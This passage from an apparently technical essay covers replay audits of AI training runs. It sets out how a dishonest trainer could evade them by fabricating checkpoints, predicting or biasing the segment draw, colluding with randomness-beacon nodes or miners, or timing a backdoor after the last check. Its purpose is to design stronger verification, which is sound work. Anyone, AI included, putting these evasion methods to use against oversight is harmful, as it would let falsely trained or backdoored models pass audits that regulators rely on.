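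Committing to a single root at the end of training is less risky if someone other than the provider has fixed the inputs, as the customer does in *OVIG*. The provider can still invent checkpoints, but it can't adjust the data or settings to make them pass replay.

### Training on data that do not exist yet

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the next update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The attempts are the training data, and the trainer cannot commit to those of day 50 in advance because the weights that produce them don't exist until day 49. The same problem arises when a model learns from its users' messages as they come in. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend pre-commitment to such training, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol.

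Choi and colleagues cover an intermediate case, where data arrive in portions and the trainer finishes each before seeing the next. The trainer commits to each portion before training on it, and the portion's contents then determine the order of its examples. Portions must be large enough that the trainer cannot try different versions of a portion until one gives a convenient order. A computer can search the roughly 3.6 million possible orders of ten examples, but not the more than 10^157 orders of a hundred.

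Rolling commitments can bring some of this protection to reinforcement learning. One round might go like this:

1. The trainer commits to the current weights, the tasks, the scoring procedure and the random seeds for the attempts.
2. The model makes its attempts.
3. The trainer commits to the complete attempts and their scores.
4. The trainer carries out the update and commits to the new weights.

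*Training Witnesses* already follows a similar order for every update. In reinforcement learning, the inspector could also recompute the scores and test whether the committed weights would have produced the recorded attempts. In large systems, some attempts come from slightly older weights than those being updated, so the record has to include which version of the weights produced each attempt.

The seeds belong in step 1 because a trainer that could choose them later might generate many sets of attempts and record only the most convenient one. Even with fixed seeds, the inspector may not get exactly the same text, because a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change one word of an attempt and everything after it. But the inspector can calculate how probable each recorded word was under the committed weights and reject attempts that are too improbable.

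Trainers have their own reasons to keep such records. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends saving every attempt in full: the model's output, its tool calls, their results and how each part of the score was calculated. These records help trainers notice when a model exploits flaws in the scoring. The tool results are the hardest part for an inspector to check. A web search run in March may return different results in June, and the inspector then has only the trainer's copy to rely on, unless the search engine's operator signed the original results.

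An inspector who wants to know whether the attempts produced the declared model needs checkpoints as well as a record of the attempts. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small networks on two standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and recorded every action and its outcome in a hash chain. Repeating the actions in the simulator confirmed that the record matched what had happened there. Liu stresses that this check cannot recover the weights over time or the optimizer state, or establish that the recorder was honest.

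### Different roots for different inspectors

A trainer that reports to two governments could send each a different root. Each government would then see a record without the data it prohibits, and neither would notice a contradiction unless they compared roots.

Web browsers had a similar problem with certificates, the signed files they use to check a website's identity. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, under which issuers enter their certificates in public logs. Each log is a Merkle tree that may only grow, and its operator regularly signs the current root.

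A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Take a log with the entries A, B, C and D and the root R4. After two more entries, E and F, the new root is

R6 = H(R4 ‖ h_EF)

where h_EF is the joint hash of E and F. An inspector who kept R4 needs only h_EF to check the new root. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, no value of h_EF that it could find would give the right result. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

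The proof shows that the log an inspector sees has only grown, but the operator could be showing another inspector a different log that has also only grown. To rule this out, inspectors have to exchange the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated. Trainers could enter their own roots in such a log under a number for each run, and everyone could then see any second root entered under the same number.

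Three states that inspect each other under a treaty hardly need a public log, since they can read the 32-byte commitment out to one another. A log is more useful when many parties rely on the record, or when some of them will join years later. *OVIG* uses a blockchain as its log and assumes that nobody can alter the entries.

### Backdated roots

A trainer that missed the deadline can also claim to have met it. If the inspectors announce the draw on 1 March, the trainer could write its record on 5 March and date the root 28 February. An inspector that received the root directly can disprove this from its own files, but a court or another government might not trust those files because the inspector could be helping the trainer.

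Haber and Stornetta proposed a remedy in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The owner of a document sends its hash to a timestamping service, which signs a certificate containing the hash, the time and a link to the previous certificate. To insert a document later, the service would have to find a hash collision or replace every certificate issued since, and customers already hold copies of those certificates. From 1995, Surety, the company they founded, also printed a hash every week in the New York Times, so anyone with access to a library could check the chain. Jia and colleagues let the trainer choose between a timestamp and a public ledger, and either would work here.

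A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but the record may be older. A trainer could complete a run in secret and then submit the old checkpoints day by day as if they were new. Adding the day's output from a randomness beacon to each entry would not prevent this, because the trainer could attach it to an old checkpoint. The random value would have to affect the training itself, for instance by setting the order of the next day's batches. A checkpoint made before the value was published would then fail when the inspector replayed the segment.

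### Lost checkpoints and broken hardware

A trainer may report that it can no longer open one of the drawn segments because a disk failed. The inspector usually cannot tell whether the disk held a real checkpoint. In the example with 20 invented segments out of 200 and ten draws, the trainer has a 34% chance of passing if the inspector excuses no losses. If the inspector excuses one, the chance rises to 74%, because the trainer can report one drawn invented segment as lost. If the inspector excuses any number of losses, the trainer always passes.

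A missing opening therefore has to count as a failure, so honest trainers can fail too. Ten segments have up to 20 checkpoints at their boundaries. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is unreadable, an honest trainer fails about 2% of the time. A second copy that fails independently lowers this to about 0.002%. For the model with 10 billion weights, a copy of all 201 checkpoints takes about 24 TB, which costs little compared with the training run. A rule could require trainers to keep two copies in separate buildings, or to leave an encrypted copy with the inspector.

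The protocol can be more lenient with lost checkpoints that the trainer reports before the draw. If the checkpoint between two segments is gone, the inspector can replay both as one long segment. The long segment should count twice in the draw, so that the trainer cannot hide invented work by merging segments. The protocol should also limit the number of mergers, because drift builds up over longer segments and the inspector has to widen its tolerance.

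If training repeats bit for bit, the trainer can recompute a lost checkpoint from the one before it and match the committed hash. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On hardware whose results vary between runs, an honestly recomputed checkpoint has a different hash, so the trainer can't use it to open the commitment.

*Training Witnesses* allows one attempt for each registered run and treats an aborted run as rejected. Otherwise a trainer could stop and start again whenever a check was about to expose it. But large runs are often interrupted for innocent reasons. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If each of these ended the attempt, even an honest trainer could not pass with a run of that size. A workable rule would let the trainer resume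 from its last committed checkpoint under the same registration. Everything committed before the interruption would stay in the log and could still be drawn for replay, so the trainer could not avoid checks on it by faking a crash.

Honestly trained segments sometimes fail the replay. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, about 3% of honest runs of an image-recognition network failed because the chips did not repeat some calculations exactly. *OVIG* allows for a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, which then loses its payment and part or all of its deposit. If the penalty taken from the deposit is ten times the payment, this risk costs an honest provider 5.5% of the payment on average. That may be acceptable in a commercial contract, but a regulator could hardly revoke a licence over a single failed replay.

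If a replay result falls outside the tolerance, the inspector still has the evidence and can investigate further. It can repeat the segment on another machine, compare the size of the error with that of other segments, and replay the neighbouring ones. None of this is possible when the checkpoint is missing. A protocol can therefore allow these checks for results outside the tolerance while still treating every missing checkpoint as a failure.

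## What goes wrong if the trainer can foresee the choice?

In the example with 200 segments, a trainer that has fabricated 20 of them has a 34% chance of getting through ten replays. That figure assumes that, given what the trainer knows when it commits, every set of ten segments is equally likely to be chosen, but the trainer may know everything else. *OVIG* assumes a dishonest provider that knows the task and all the verification rules, and separately assumes that the provider cannot predict the selection. Nguyen and colleagues state that their detection formula holds only if the scientist cannot see the draws before committing the whole run.

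The chance of passing is the chance that the draw misses every fabricated segment. If all sets of ten segments are equally likely to be drawn, this chance is the same wherever the trainer puts its 20 fabricated segments. If some sets are more likely than others, it depends on where the fabricated segments are, which the trainer decides.

### Knowing part of the draw

A trainer can profit from knowing much less than the full list.

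| What the trainer knows when it commits | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the draw | 34% |
| Four of the ten segments that the inspector will replay | 52% |
| Ten segments that the inspector will not replay | 57% |
| That the inspector replays every 20th segment from a random start | 90% |
| Twenty segments that the inspector will not replay | 100% |

*200 segments, 20 of them fabricated, ten replays.*

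In the second row, the trainer computes the four known segments honestly, so inspectors have only six draws left to find any of the 20 fabricated segments among the other 196. In the third, it puts half of its fabricated segments where inspectors won't look, but they could still draw the others.

The fourth row involves no leak. An inspector who picks a random number from 1 to 20 and replays every 20th segment from there gives each segment the same 5% chance of selection as an ordinary draw, but only 20 different draws are possible. If the trainer fabricates segments 3, 23, 43 and so on, plus segments 4, 24, 44 and so on, the inspector will catch it with only two of the 20 starting numbers. Besides giving each segment an equal chance, the inspector therefore has to select segments as independently of one another as possible.

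These differences change how large a penalty has to be to deter cheating. If a cheating trainer has a 34% chance of passing, the penalty for being caught has to exceed about half of what the trainer gains by cheating. At 57% it has to exceed 1.35 times the gain, and at 90% it has to exceed nine times the gain.

The same problem arises in planning patrols. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) describes two rangers who protect four areas of a reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. They choose at random among three patrol plans. A poacher who watches a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unprotected in the afternoon. If a ranger shows up, the rangers are following the third plan, which leaves two areas unprotected in the afternoon. If no ranger shows up, they are following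 one of the other two plans, which both leave the same area unprotected.

Xu and colleagues prove that when the number of guards is fixed and all of them are always on duty, learning whether one target has a guard always reveals something about the others, unless the answer was certain from the start. A fixed number of replays has the same effect. Once the trainer learns that one segment will be replayed, the chance for each of the others falls from 5% to 9 in 199, or 4.5%. This tells the trainer little, but the trainer learns much more if the inspector chooses among a few prepared lists, because a single known segment may then reveal the whole list.

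An inspector could try to work out what the trainer has learned and adjust the draw accordingly. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) takes this approach for an attacker who may find out whether one target is protected. Xu and colleagues advise against it, because defenders rarely know which target's status has leaked and an attacker can spread false hints to lure guards away from its real goal. They recommend the most random plan that still gives each target its required level of protection. Such a plan is hard to compute for rangers, who cannot be in two places at once. It is easier for an inspector of training runs, who can load checkpoints in any order.

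### Replaying the largest weight changes

The trainer can also foresee the choice if the inspector applies a known rule to numbers that the trainer supplies. In the original Proof-of-Learning scheme by Jia and colleagues, for example, the inspector replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data.

Jia and colleagues chose this rule because a forgery should show up among the largest updates. Honest updates tend to be small, because large steps overshoot the values that training is meant to reach. Someone who forges a record with less computation than the original run has to cover the same distance in fewer steps, perhaps by training briefly at a high learning rate, or leave a jump where the invented part meets the stolen model. An inspector who can check only a few updates would therefore be more likely to catch a forgery by checking the largest ones than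 by picking at random.

This is a sensible way to find a careless forger, but the rule contains no randomness, so a trainer can apply it to a draft of its record before committing. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that a dishonest trainer can influence which updates such a rule selects. A commitment does not prevent this, because the trainer can arrange the record before committing to it.

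The same objection applies to any rule based on values in the record, such as replaying the segments with the highest error or those next to a reported hardware failure. A choice derived from a hash of the whole record is harder to steer, though a trainer may be able to try many versions of the record until one gives a convenient choice.

A protocol should therefore include some replays chosen at random, in a way that nothing in the record can influence. The inspector can add targeted replays, for instance of a suspected jump between two runs, but these should not reduce the number of random ones. Suppose the inspector splits ten replays evenly between the segments with the largest changes and segments drawn at random. A trainer that keeps its 20 fabricated segments out of the top five then passes 58% of the time, compared with 34% if all ten are drawn at random.

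Inspectors can avoid the problem of selection by using tests that need little computation and can be applied to every segment, as Baker and colleagues point out. One constraint they list is that the performance of successive checkpoints should follow scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. The trainer will know these tests and may shape its record to satisfy them, but it will have no untested segment in which to hide invented work.

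### Draws that the trainer sees during the run

To save storage, the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues draws segments after each pass through the data, so the scientist sees part of the selection while training continues. Each draw comes after the scientist has committed to the checkpoints it concerns, so the scientist cannot adapt them. But the total number of draws is fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that after the last one, the scientist knows nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk.

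How much of the run this exposes depends on the number of draws, k. If k points fall at random on a line, they divide it into k + 1 gaps, and on average all the gaps are equally long. The last point therefore lies on average at

k / (k + 1)

of the length, and the gap after it takes up the remaining 1/(k + 1). With ten draws, about 9% of the run is left after the last one. With three draws it is 25%, and with 29 it is about 3%.

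In a run of 100 days with ten draws, the trainer can expect about nine days after the last draw with no risk of detection. In one run out of ten, all ten draws fall within the first 160 of the 200 segments, which leaves at least the last 20 days unchecked. The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance whether to cheat. It can train honestly, count the draws, and cheat only if the last one comes early enough to make it worthwhile. The end of a run is also a convenient time to plant a backdoor, since little training follows that might weaken it.

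Even before the last draw, the trainer can work out how likely the remaining segments are to be replayed. If eight of the ten draws have appeared by day 50, only two remain for the 100 segments still to come, so each one's chance of being replayed has dropped from 5% to 2%.

In Dresher's classical game-theoretic model of inspections, an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this model to several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that become most valuable once there is enough for a bomb. When no visits are left, the inspected party violates the rules as often as it likes.

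The inspector can reduce the damage by saving visits for later. Suppose there are three periods, one visit, one intended violation, and a penalty as large as the reward. According to von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first, second, and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4, and 1/2. This leaves the last period uninspected half the time, compared with two thirds of the time if all three periods were equally likely. If the inspector can commit to such a schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules while a visit remains, but it can still break them after the last visit without being caught, however well the inspector plans.

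### A separate coin toss for each segment

The trainer can count down the remaining replays only because the total is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues propose, as future work, dropping the fixed total and deciding independently whether to replay each segment. The probability of replaying a segment would be kℓ/N, where k is the intended number of replays, ℓ is the number of updates in a segment and N is the number in the whole run. In the example with 100,000 updates, segments of 500 and ten intended replays, this probability is 5%. After each daily commitment, the inspector would make a separate random choice for each of the day's two segments.

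With coin tosses, each segment has a 5% chance of being selected, however many the inspector has already selected, so a trainer faces the same risk per segment on day 99 as on day 1. If it fabricates 20 segments, its chance of passing is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36%, only slightly more than with a fixed draw of ten. Coin tosses also remove the advantage shown in the second row of the table above. A trainer that learns of four selected segments knows only to compute those four honestly, and if it fabricates 20 others, its chance of passing is still 36%.

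Election officials can use the same method to check vote counts. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes selecting paper ballots for an audit by tossing a biased coin for each one. Officials don't need to know the total number of ballots, so they can start selecting in polling places on election night and sample postal votes as they arrive. Coin tosses work equally well for a training run that may stop early or continue longer than planned, since its total number of segments is also unknown in advance.

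The drawback is that the workload varies. In the example, the inspector replays ten segments on average, but the number is between 5 and 15 in 93% of runs and exceeds 15 in about 4%. Fifteen replays take 7.5% of the original computation, compared with 5% for ten. An audit that expects to examine 1,000 ballots from a much larger pool will rarely be off by more than 6 or 7%, but with ten expected replays, deviations of a third are quite normal.

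If an inspector stops selecting segments after 12 replays because the budget is used up, a trainer that knows this limit can count the selections and will know after the twelfth that the rest of the run won't be checked. It is safer to keep selecting segments and queue them for replay. Ottoboni and colleagues note that officials can set selected ballots aside and examine them later, and an inspector can do the same with checkpoints. The trainer, or preferably the inspector, stores the selected segments until there is time to replay them.

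The coins can have different biases. Ottoboni and colleagues mention an earlier method for election audits that selects each batch of votes with a probability related to how much error the batch could contain. An inspector could similarly give segments with large weight changes a higher probability of replay, as long as no segment's probability falls below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 4%, a trainer with 20 fabricated segments passes at most 44% of the time, however it arranges its record.

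Tossing a coin for every item is tedious if there are millions of them. Ottoboni and colleagues therefore let a computer draw the distance to the next selected ballot. The chance that it is the j-th one from here is

p (1 − p)^(j − 1)

where p is the probability of heads. The result is statistically the same as separate tosses. In a training run, however, an inspector who draws this distance in advance has created a secret. If the next selected segment is the 30th from now, the 29 before it are safe, and a trainer that finds out has two weeks to itself. With only two segments a day, the inspector can just as well toss the coins each evening.

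The random numbers must also be new for each draw. A computer usually derives a long series of tosses from one starting value, the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can calculate them all. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that someone who learned the seed before the order of the ballots was fixed might arrange the ballots so that the audit sampled only those supporting a false result. They suggest that polling places generate their own seeds after stacking the ballots. For daily draws, this means a new seed after each day's root. If a single seed for the whole run were published on day 1, the trainer could calculate all 200 tosses.

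### Waiting for the end of the run

The inspector can draw all the segments after the trainer has committed to the last one, so that the trainer learns nothing from the draw that it could still use. *OVIG* and ReplayAudit both do this. Drawing at the end also lets the inspector fix the number of replays in advance. The trainer can still commit to a root every day, even though the inspector doesn't draw every day.

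The trainer has to keep every checkpoint until the draw, so the storage needed depends mainly on how often it saves. *OVIG* keeps only the states at the ends of each interval. Lengthening the intervals from one update to 2,000 reduced the evidence for a Qwen3 language model by a factor of almost 2,000, and the protocol still detected all the attacks in its tests. For a model with a trillion weights, 201 checkpoints would take up about 2.4 PB, which is a lot of storage but costs little compared with a training run of that size.

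The delay is a more serious drawback for a regulator. If the trainer starts using forbidden data on day 10, a draw on day 100 can't reveal this until the model is finished. Draws during the run may expose the violation while there is still time to stop it.

An inspector who wants early warning and can insist on full storage may combine the two. It tosses coins with a 2.5% chance of heads every day, and after the final commitment it tosses again for every segment in the run, with the same probability. Following the formula that Ottoboni and colleagues give for repeated rounds, the overall chance for each segment is

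1 − (1 − 0.025)² ≈ 4.9%

which is almost the same as a single round at 5%. Until the second round, no segment is safe, including those that the first round passed over.

If full storage is too expensive, independent tosses during the run are the better choice. Revealing a fixed number of draws one by one protects the end of the run less than either full storage or independent tosses, so there is little reason to use it.

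### Leaks through staff and preparations

If an inspectorate draws its list before the trainer commits, somebody has to keep the list secret, possibly for months. This kind of secrecy failed in the United States, where a public board, the PCAOB, inspects a selection of the audits that accounting firms have carried out. The accounting firm KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections, and its senior staff obtained the board's confidential lists of planned ones. They then had colleagues review and revise the papers for certain audits after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG admitted these facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

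The lists apparently leaked through ordinary job changes. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that a supervisor at the board downloaded inspection material before leaving for a job at KPMG. An inspector still at the board allegedly supplied more and later joined the firm too, and a third employee passed on inspection plans while applying for a job there. The alleged misconduct lasted from 2015 until February 2017. AI companies and the bodies that might inspect them would presumably recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a similar leak is easy to imagine.

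KPMG needed both the list and the ability to change its papers. If the firm had deposited a hash of each set of papers when it issued the report, the later revisions would have been obvious. A replay protocol that draws segments only after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints goes further, because no list exists to steal while a leak would still be useful. This also protects the inspectors, since nobody has a reason to bribe them for a secret they do not have.

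Nuclear inspectors have long worked in a similar order. According to its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and one week elsewhere. It may carry out some inspections without notice. For fuel factories, it has developed random short-notice inspections that rely on "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator reports its stocks and movements of material almost in real time.

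The *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel factory in 1993. Every day the operator declared its new uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies in a computer mailbox, before it knew whether an inspection would follow, and then had to keep them available for an agreed time. Inspectors came eight times without warning. They could draw statistical conclusions about all the declared items from the ones they measured, including items that had arrived or been finished while no inspector was there.

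Short notice matters in a fuel factory because an operator with more warning could move a cylinder or swap its contents. A trainer cannot change a committed checkpoint unnoticed, so an inspector can announce a replay of last week's segments a month ahead without giving the trainer a chance to repair them. The announcement is harmful only if the trainer can learn something from it about segments it has not yet committed.

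The inspectors' preparations can quite easily give away which segments they will replay. Suppose the trainer plans to run segments 1 to 100 on one type of chip and 101 to 200 on another, and the inspectorate orders only the first type for its own data centre. The trainer can guess that the second half won't be replayed. A request for part of the data set, a reservation of computing time for certain weeks or a contract for exactly three replays may be just as informative. Inspectors' travel bookings could be too, if the replay has to take place on the trainer's premises.

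The inspectorate can guard against this by preparing for every segment it might draw. It needs access to every type of chip in the declared plan, working copies of all the software versions, and computing time throughout the run, some of which will go unused. If it cannot prepare for every segment, it should at least hold the trainer's commitment before starting any preparation that depends on which segments were selected.

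## Where can an unpredictable choice come from?

After receiving the trainer's root, the inspector's own computer can instantly generate the random number needed to pick the segments. The trainer can't predict the number, and the choice doesn't have to stay secret for long because the trainer has already submitted the root. This method is enough if the trainer is the only party the inspector has to guard against.

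Nobody else can tell whether an inspector's number was random. A bribed inspector could pick ten honest segments and report that the run passed. An inspector working for a rival state could pick the segments with the most valuable data. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues warn in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (2019) that an auditor who secretly controls the sample can make an audit find too few faulty items or too many. Honest inspectors also cannot disprove an accusation that they rigged the choice.

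### Tossing a coin together

The trainer and the inspector can each contribute a number. If they just exchange numbers, whoever sends second can pick one that gives a convenient result. To prevent this, each first sends the hash of a long random number. Then both reveal their numbers. The hash of the two numbers together becomes the seed for the draw, and this seed is unpredictable as long as at least one party is honest.

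The party that reveals its number last still has an advantage. If the inspector reveals first, the trainer knows both numbers and can work out which ten segments will be replayed before it reveals its own. The trainer can then claim to have lost its number if any of those segments is fabricated. If the two sides start again, a trainer that fabricated 20 of 200 segments has a 56% chance of passing instead of 34%.

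*Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) describes all designs for jointly producing random numbers as patches for this problem. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that ordinary protocols cannot fully solve it when half the parties may cheat. Exchanging the result in many small steps reduces the cheater's advantage, but slowly. According to *Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016), two parties need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε to limit the bias to ε, so limiting it to 1% takes on the order of a hundred rounds.

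Inspections allow a simpler solution, which is to count a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection. A trainer that refuses because the draw hit a fabricated segment then only exchanges one failure for another. For this to work, the trainer has to be the one that reveals last:

1. The trainer sends its root and the hash of its random number.
2. The inspector replies with its own random number, unhashed.
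3. The trainer reveals its number, and both sides compute the seed.

The inspector picks its number without knowing the trainer's, and the trainer fixes its record and number before seeing the inspector's, so neither can pick a number that steers the draw. If the inspector revealed last, it could abandon draws it disliked, and a trainer could hardly punish its own inspector for that. The rule also penalizes an honest trainer that has lost its number, but the number is only 32 bytes and easy to back up.

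Joint tossing does not protect third parties from a trainer and an inspector who collude. They can agree on both numbers in advance, and their messages will still look normal.

### Dice in front of witnesses

Election officials face the same suspicion and often deal with it by rolling dice in public. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Colorado introduced these audits statewide in 2017. Its counties must submit their lists of ballots and the machines' reading of each one before the dice are rolled, just as a trainer would have to commit to checkpoints before inspectors choose segments. At a public meeting, participants then roll ten-sided dice until they have a 20-digit number. Published software turns that number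 into a list of ballots to check, and anyone can run the software again to confirm the list.

Twenty digits are more than enough for a replay check, because they allow 10^20 different seeds and there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to pick ten segments out of 200. Slightly loaded dice do little harm. If one face of every die came up 20% of the time instead of 10%, the most likely 20-digit number would still come up only about once in 10^14 attempts. The danger is someone who controls the roll completely. Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017) note in *Malleability of the blockchain’s entropy* that a skilled conjurer can fool a whole crowd with a coin toss. People who were not in the room have to rely on the witnesses and the recording.

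Dice require no cryptography or outside service, so they suit a single draw at the end of a run. Meeting every evening for 100 days to toss a coin would become a burden.

### The NIST beacon

A public randomness beacon can supply an unpredictable choice without a meeting. NIST, the US standards institute, has run a prototype since 2013. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest had pointed out to the institute that public random numbers could help with auditing voting machines. Its current beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a serial number, the time, a signature and the hash of the previous value. Because of these hashes, even NIST can't replace an old value without being noticed.

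Users still have to trust NIST not to leak future values. An employee or an intruder could generate a year's worth of values in advance and give them to a trainer, and the signatures and hashes would still be valid. The design by Kelsey and colleagues limits this risk by letting the operator mix in outside values that nobody could have known earlier. This shows that the operator did not compute the values that follow before that point.

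Users can also combine beacons from several countries. Each value a beacon publishes includes a commitment to a random number that the beacon will reveal a minute later. Every beacon therefore fixes its number before seeing the others', so the combined result is random if at least one operator is honest. A dishonest operator could still wait to see the other values and then withhold its own, so users need a rule for missing values that doesn't give that operator another chance at a favorable result.

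NIST's page, last updated in February 2025, still labels the service a beta version and work in progress. In January 2025 NIST said it was still developing the reference by Kelsey and colleagues, which has been a draft since 2019. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder have also opened a second beacon, CURBy, which generates its numbers from quantum measurements and publishes them daily, as Help Net Security's *CURBy* reports.

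The NIST beacon is probably good enough for an American regulator inspecting an American company, since the company would have to corrupt a second agency to predict the draw. A Chinese company would have less reason to accept it.

### How drand produces a round

drand is software that lets a group of organisations run a beacon together, so that no single member can foresee or change its values. The best-known group is the League of Entropy, which the Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* describes as under the care of that association, based in Zug in Switzerland.

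The members begin by creating a private key that none of them ever holds. Each has only a share of it. drand's *Cryptography* explains the method, which rests on the fact that two points determine a line. Take the secret number 7 and the line 7 + 3x. Member 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, member 2 gets 13, and member 3 gets 16. Any two of them can work out where the line crosses x = 0:

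members 1 and 2: 2 · 10 − 13 = 7

members 1 and 3: (3 · 10 − 16) / 2 = 7

One share reveals nothing, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 anywhere. To require t members instead of two, drand replaces the line with a curve that t points determine, and it calculates with remainders after division by a very large prime number. Each member deals out shares of its own secret and adds up the shares it receives, so nobody chooses the curve, and the key is the sum of all the members' secrets.

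In drand's newer mode, a round then works as follows:

1. At the scheduled time, each member converts the round number into a point P on an elliptic curve, using a hash function. It multiplies P by its share s_i to get a partial signature, σ_i = s_i · P. Nobody can feasibly work out s_i from σ_i.
2. The members send each other their partial signatures and check them.
3. Anyone who has t partial signatures combines them by the same rule as the shares. In the example, 2σ_1 − σ_2 = 7 · P, which is the signature under the group's key. The key itself never appears.
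4. The hash of this signature is the random value of the round.

Each round number has only one valid signature, whichever members contribute to it. A member gains nothing by withholding its part, because the others finish without it. Anyone can check the signature against the group's public key, even years later.

Bonneau put the network at 20 nodes in March 2025, of which 11 have to sign. drand's *Join us as a partner!* puts the coalition at 15 organisations. If some of these organisations run more than one node, fewer than 11 of them could reach the threshold, so an inspectorate should check who runs which nodes before relying on the network. The original network publishes a value every 30 seconds, and a newer one called quicknet has published one every three seconds since August 2023, according to drand (2023). The service was in use in 2025 and 2026. Two new members joined in March 2025,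 and Cloudflare updated its documentation of the beacon in April 2026. drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) describes how a change to the Ethereum blockchain in 2025 let programs there verify quicknet values efficiently.

### What colluding members could do

drand's *Security Model* sets out what an attacker gains at each level of control. With ten of the 20 nodes, it learns nothing about future values. It can stop the network, because the other ten are one short of the threshold. With 11, it can compute every future value but still cannot change any of them.

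In a replay scheme, a trainer that can foresee the beacon's value can pass with certainty, and the beacon's output looks no different. The damage lasts until the network restarts with a new key. drand recommends that members often issue each other new shares, which makes the shares an attacker has already collected useless if it has fewer than 11. But the new shares belong to the same key, so an attacker that once held 11 at the same time can compute every later value under that key.

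An attacker with too few nodes to compute a value alone may still see it early. Suppose it takes nine of the 20 nodes offline and controls one of the remaining 11. The other ten send it their partial signatures, and if it withholds its own, only it has the 11 needed to complete the value. An inspector who accepts roots "until the value appears" would then give anyone working with the attacker time to adjust their records. The deadline should be a clock time before the round is due, because honest nodes do not sign until the round is due.

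Anyone who could calculate drand's private key from its public key could predict its values without colluding with anyone. That would require breaking the elliptic curve BLS12-381. This is not one of the common 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are broken, but its keys are about as long, and an inspectorate cannot rule out that the December 2026 findings affect it too until their details are public. The NIST beacon is less exposed because its values come from physical random number generators, so someone who broke its signature scheme could forge a value but not predict one. An inspectorate that wants to use drand now can add the digits of a dice roll to the seed, which keeps the draw unpredictable even if the curve is broken.

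### What it costs to bias a block hash

Blockchains also produce values that nobody knows in advance, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block for the draw. In Bitcoin, computers called miners try out versions of a block until one has a hash below a certain limit, which takes the whole network about ten minutes. A miner's operator earns a reward for finding a valid block, but can also calculate which segments the block's hash would select and discard the block if they dislike the selection.

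Pierrot and Wesolowski worked out what this achieves. Let μ be the chance that a random block suits the attacker and α the attacker's share of all mining power. If it discards every unsuitable block it finds, its chance of success rises from μ to

μ / (1 − α(1 − μ))

and it gives up on average

α(1 − μ) / (1 − α(1 − μ))

block rewards. An attacker with a quarter of the mining power can raise its chance in a simple coin toss from 50% to 57%. At 2017 prices this cost about $7,600. A more elaborate strategy, which also tries to replace unsuitable blocks after publication, gave it 60% for about $53,000, and a day's head start raised that to 74%. Pierrot and Wesolowski therefore disagreed with an earlier analysis by Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder, who had judged block hashes secure enough for practical use.

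In the example with 20 fabricated segments, μ is 34%. A trainer allied with a quarter of the miners would pass 41% of the time and sacrifice a fifth of a block reward on average. The reward has since fallen from 12.5 to 3.125 bitcoins, so the attempt would cost about 0.6 bitcoin plus lost transaction fees. If every miner cooperated, the trainer would certainly pass but would have to compensate them for about two blocks, or six bitcoins. Pierrot and Wesolowski doubt that all miners would quietly cooperate, but the sum is trivial compared with the price of a large training run.

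An inspector can offset the simple attack with more replays. The first formula never gives more than μ/(1 − α), so controlling a quarter of the mining power raises the chance of passing by at most a third. When a tenth of the segments are fabricated, three additional replays cancel out that increase. They would not help against a trainer that had bribed nearly all the miners.

Bentov and colleagues proved that no calculation over many blocks can remove the bias if the attacker's budget is unlimited. An attacker with a share p of the mining power can always bias a single bit by at least p/12, which is about two percentage points for a quarter of the power. If the attacker's budget is limited, the bias ε can be made as small as desired, but the number of blocks needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A bias of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 blocks, or ten weeks. They also saw a problem with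 using closing prices on stock exchanges, because someone who controls the price display could alter the last digits.

Ethereum's random value has a similar weakness. The participants who propose blocks contribute to it in turn, and each can withhold its contribution by giving up its reward. Bonneau cites a 2024 analysis in which Alpturer and Weinberg found that withholding can be profitable.

### Making the last contribution blind

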